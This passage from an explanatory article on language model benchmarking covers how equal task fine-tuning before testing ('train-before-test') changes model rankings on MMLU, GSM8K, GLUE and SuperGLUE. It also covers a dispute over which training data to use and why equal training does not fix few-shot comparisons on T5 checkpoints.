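| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models' lead over untrained copies, after task training | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The second row reports a check on the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained some older models on the task data for one pass and left copies of them unchanged. The trained models gained a lead over the copies much like that of the newer models, and training both groups further removed it.

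All the models had five solved examples in the prompt for both benchmarks. The newer ones still led by 19 points on GSM8K, so a few examples did not make up for differences in earlier training.

Memorised test questions cannot easily explain the pattern. Newer models had no significant lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those questions as multiple choice, listing the options in the prompt, a lead about as large as on MMLU appeared. The lead on MMLU disappeared when they stopped listing the options. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models' advantage was mainly in answering multiple-choice questions.

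Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher after fine-tuning, so this much fine-tuning did not make all models equally good. The equation explained 99 per cent of the variation on MMLU and 96 per cent on GSM8K. The fine-tuning removed the lead of newer models over older ones with similar computation, but left the differences between small and large models.

Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the rankings on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved by 21. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found that contamination seldom changes rankings. Differences in task training may change them more often because developers vary so much in how thoroughly they prepare a model for a given kind of task.

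### The remedy on GLUE and SuperGLUE

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, nine of them from GLUE or SuperGLUE, including RTE, WiC and BoolQ. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

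The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks rank a fraction (1 + τ) / 2 of model pairs in the same order, so average agreement rose from 76 to 88 per cent of model pairs.

Fine-tuning could make rankings agree for a trivial reason, such as some models being easier to fine-tune. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any task training, by how well they predicted new text from 2025. These rankings agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (average τ of 0.78). Task training seems to have brought out differences that already existed between the base models.

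Zhang and colleagues applied the method only to benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. This excludes CB, COPA and WSC, the tasks on which earlier exposure is likely to matter most.

Zhang and colleagues also used parameter-efficient fine-tuning to save computation. If earlier exposure helps such methods more than it helps full fine-tuning, the training may not fully equalise the models. They suggest incomplete adaptation is one reason the rankings still disagree.

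### A dispute over the training data

The choice of training data can greatly change a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A comparison that gives every model the same data may therefore favour the models that suit that data.

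Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one labelled example. Reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the form of the task. The model then answers each test question several times, and the training rewards answers that agree with the majority. Changing the labelled example changed the result by less than one point.

This method trains the model on the test questions without their answers. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both. SuperGLUE's ban on using the test questions would still rule out the method.

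Wang and Heckel's results support equal preparation. In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. However, models that had learned from the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead.

A single example cannot teach a model to solve competition problems, so here too the label mainly helps the model use what it learned earlier.

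### Why equal training does not rescue few-shot comparisons

Equal task training suits someone choosing a model to fine-tune, because every candidate will be trained on the task anyway and the scores after training are the ones that matter. It is less useful for someone who wants to use a model as it is, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping ordinary evaluation for that purpose.

Giving every model the same task training does not work for comparing few-shot methods or prompt tuning. If every checkpoint were trained on RTE's 2,500 examples before a prompt was tuned on 16, they would all have already learned the task, like the original T5. The experiment would then measure how well 16 examples bring out an existing skill, not how well a method teaches the skill from those examples.

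Giving every model the same task training would also not correct inflation that differs between methods. In the earlier example, B overtook A only on the exposed checkpoint. If every checkpoint received the same exposure, B would beat A on all of them. The results would be consistent but wrong for anyone who wanted to adapt a model to a new task.

Training every checkpoint on the general form of the task could still help, if the training uses unrelated questions and leaves out the evaluated task. The experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this can remove much of the difference, since training on the MMLU data also removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice version of HellaSwag. Training the T5 checkpoints this way would reduce the advantage the original T5 gets from knowing how to answer. But the original T5 would still have its earlier training on RTE, so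 a fair few-shot test would have to start from T5.1.1 or another checkpoint without that training.
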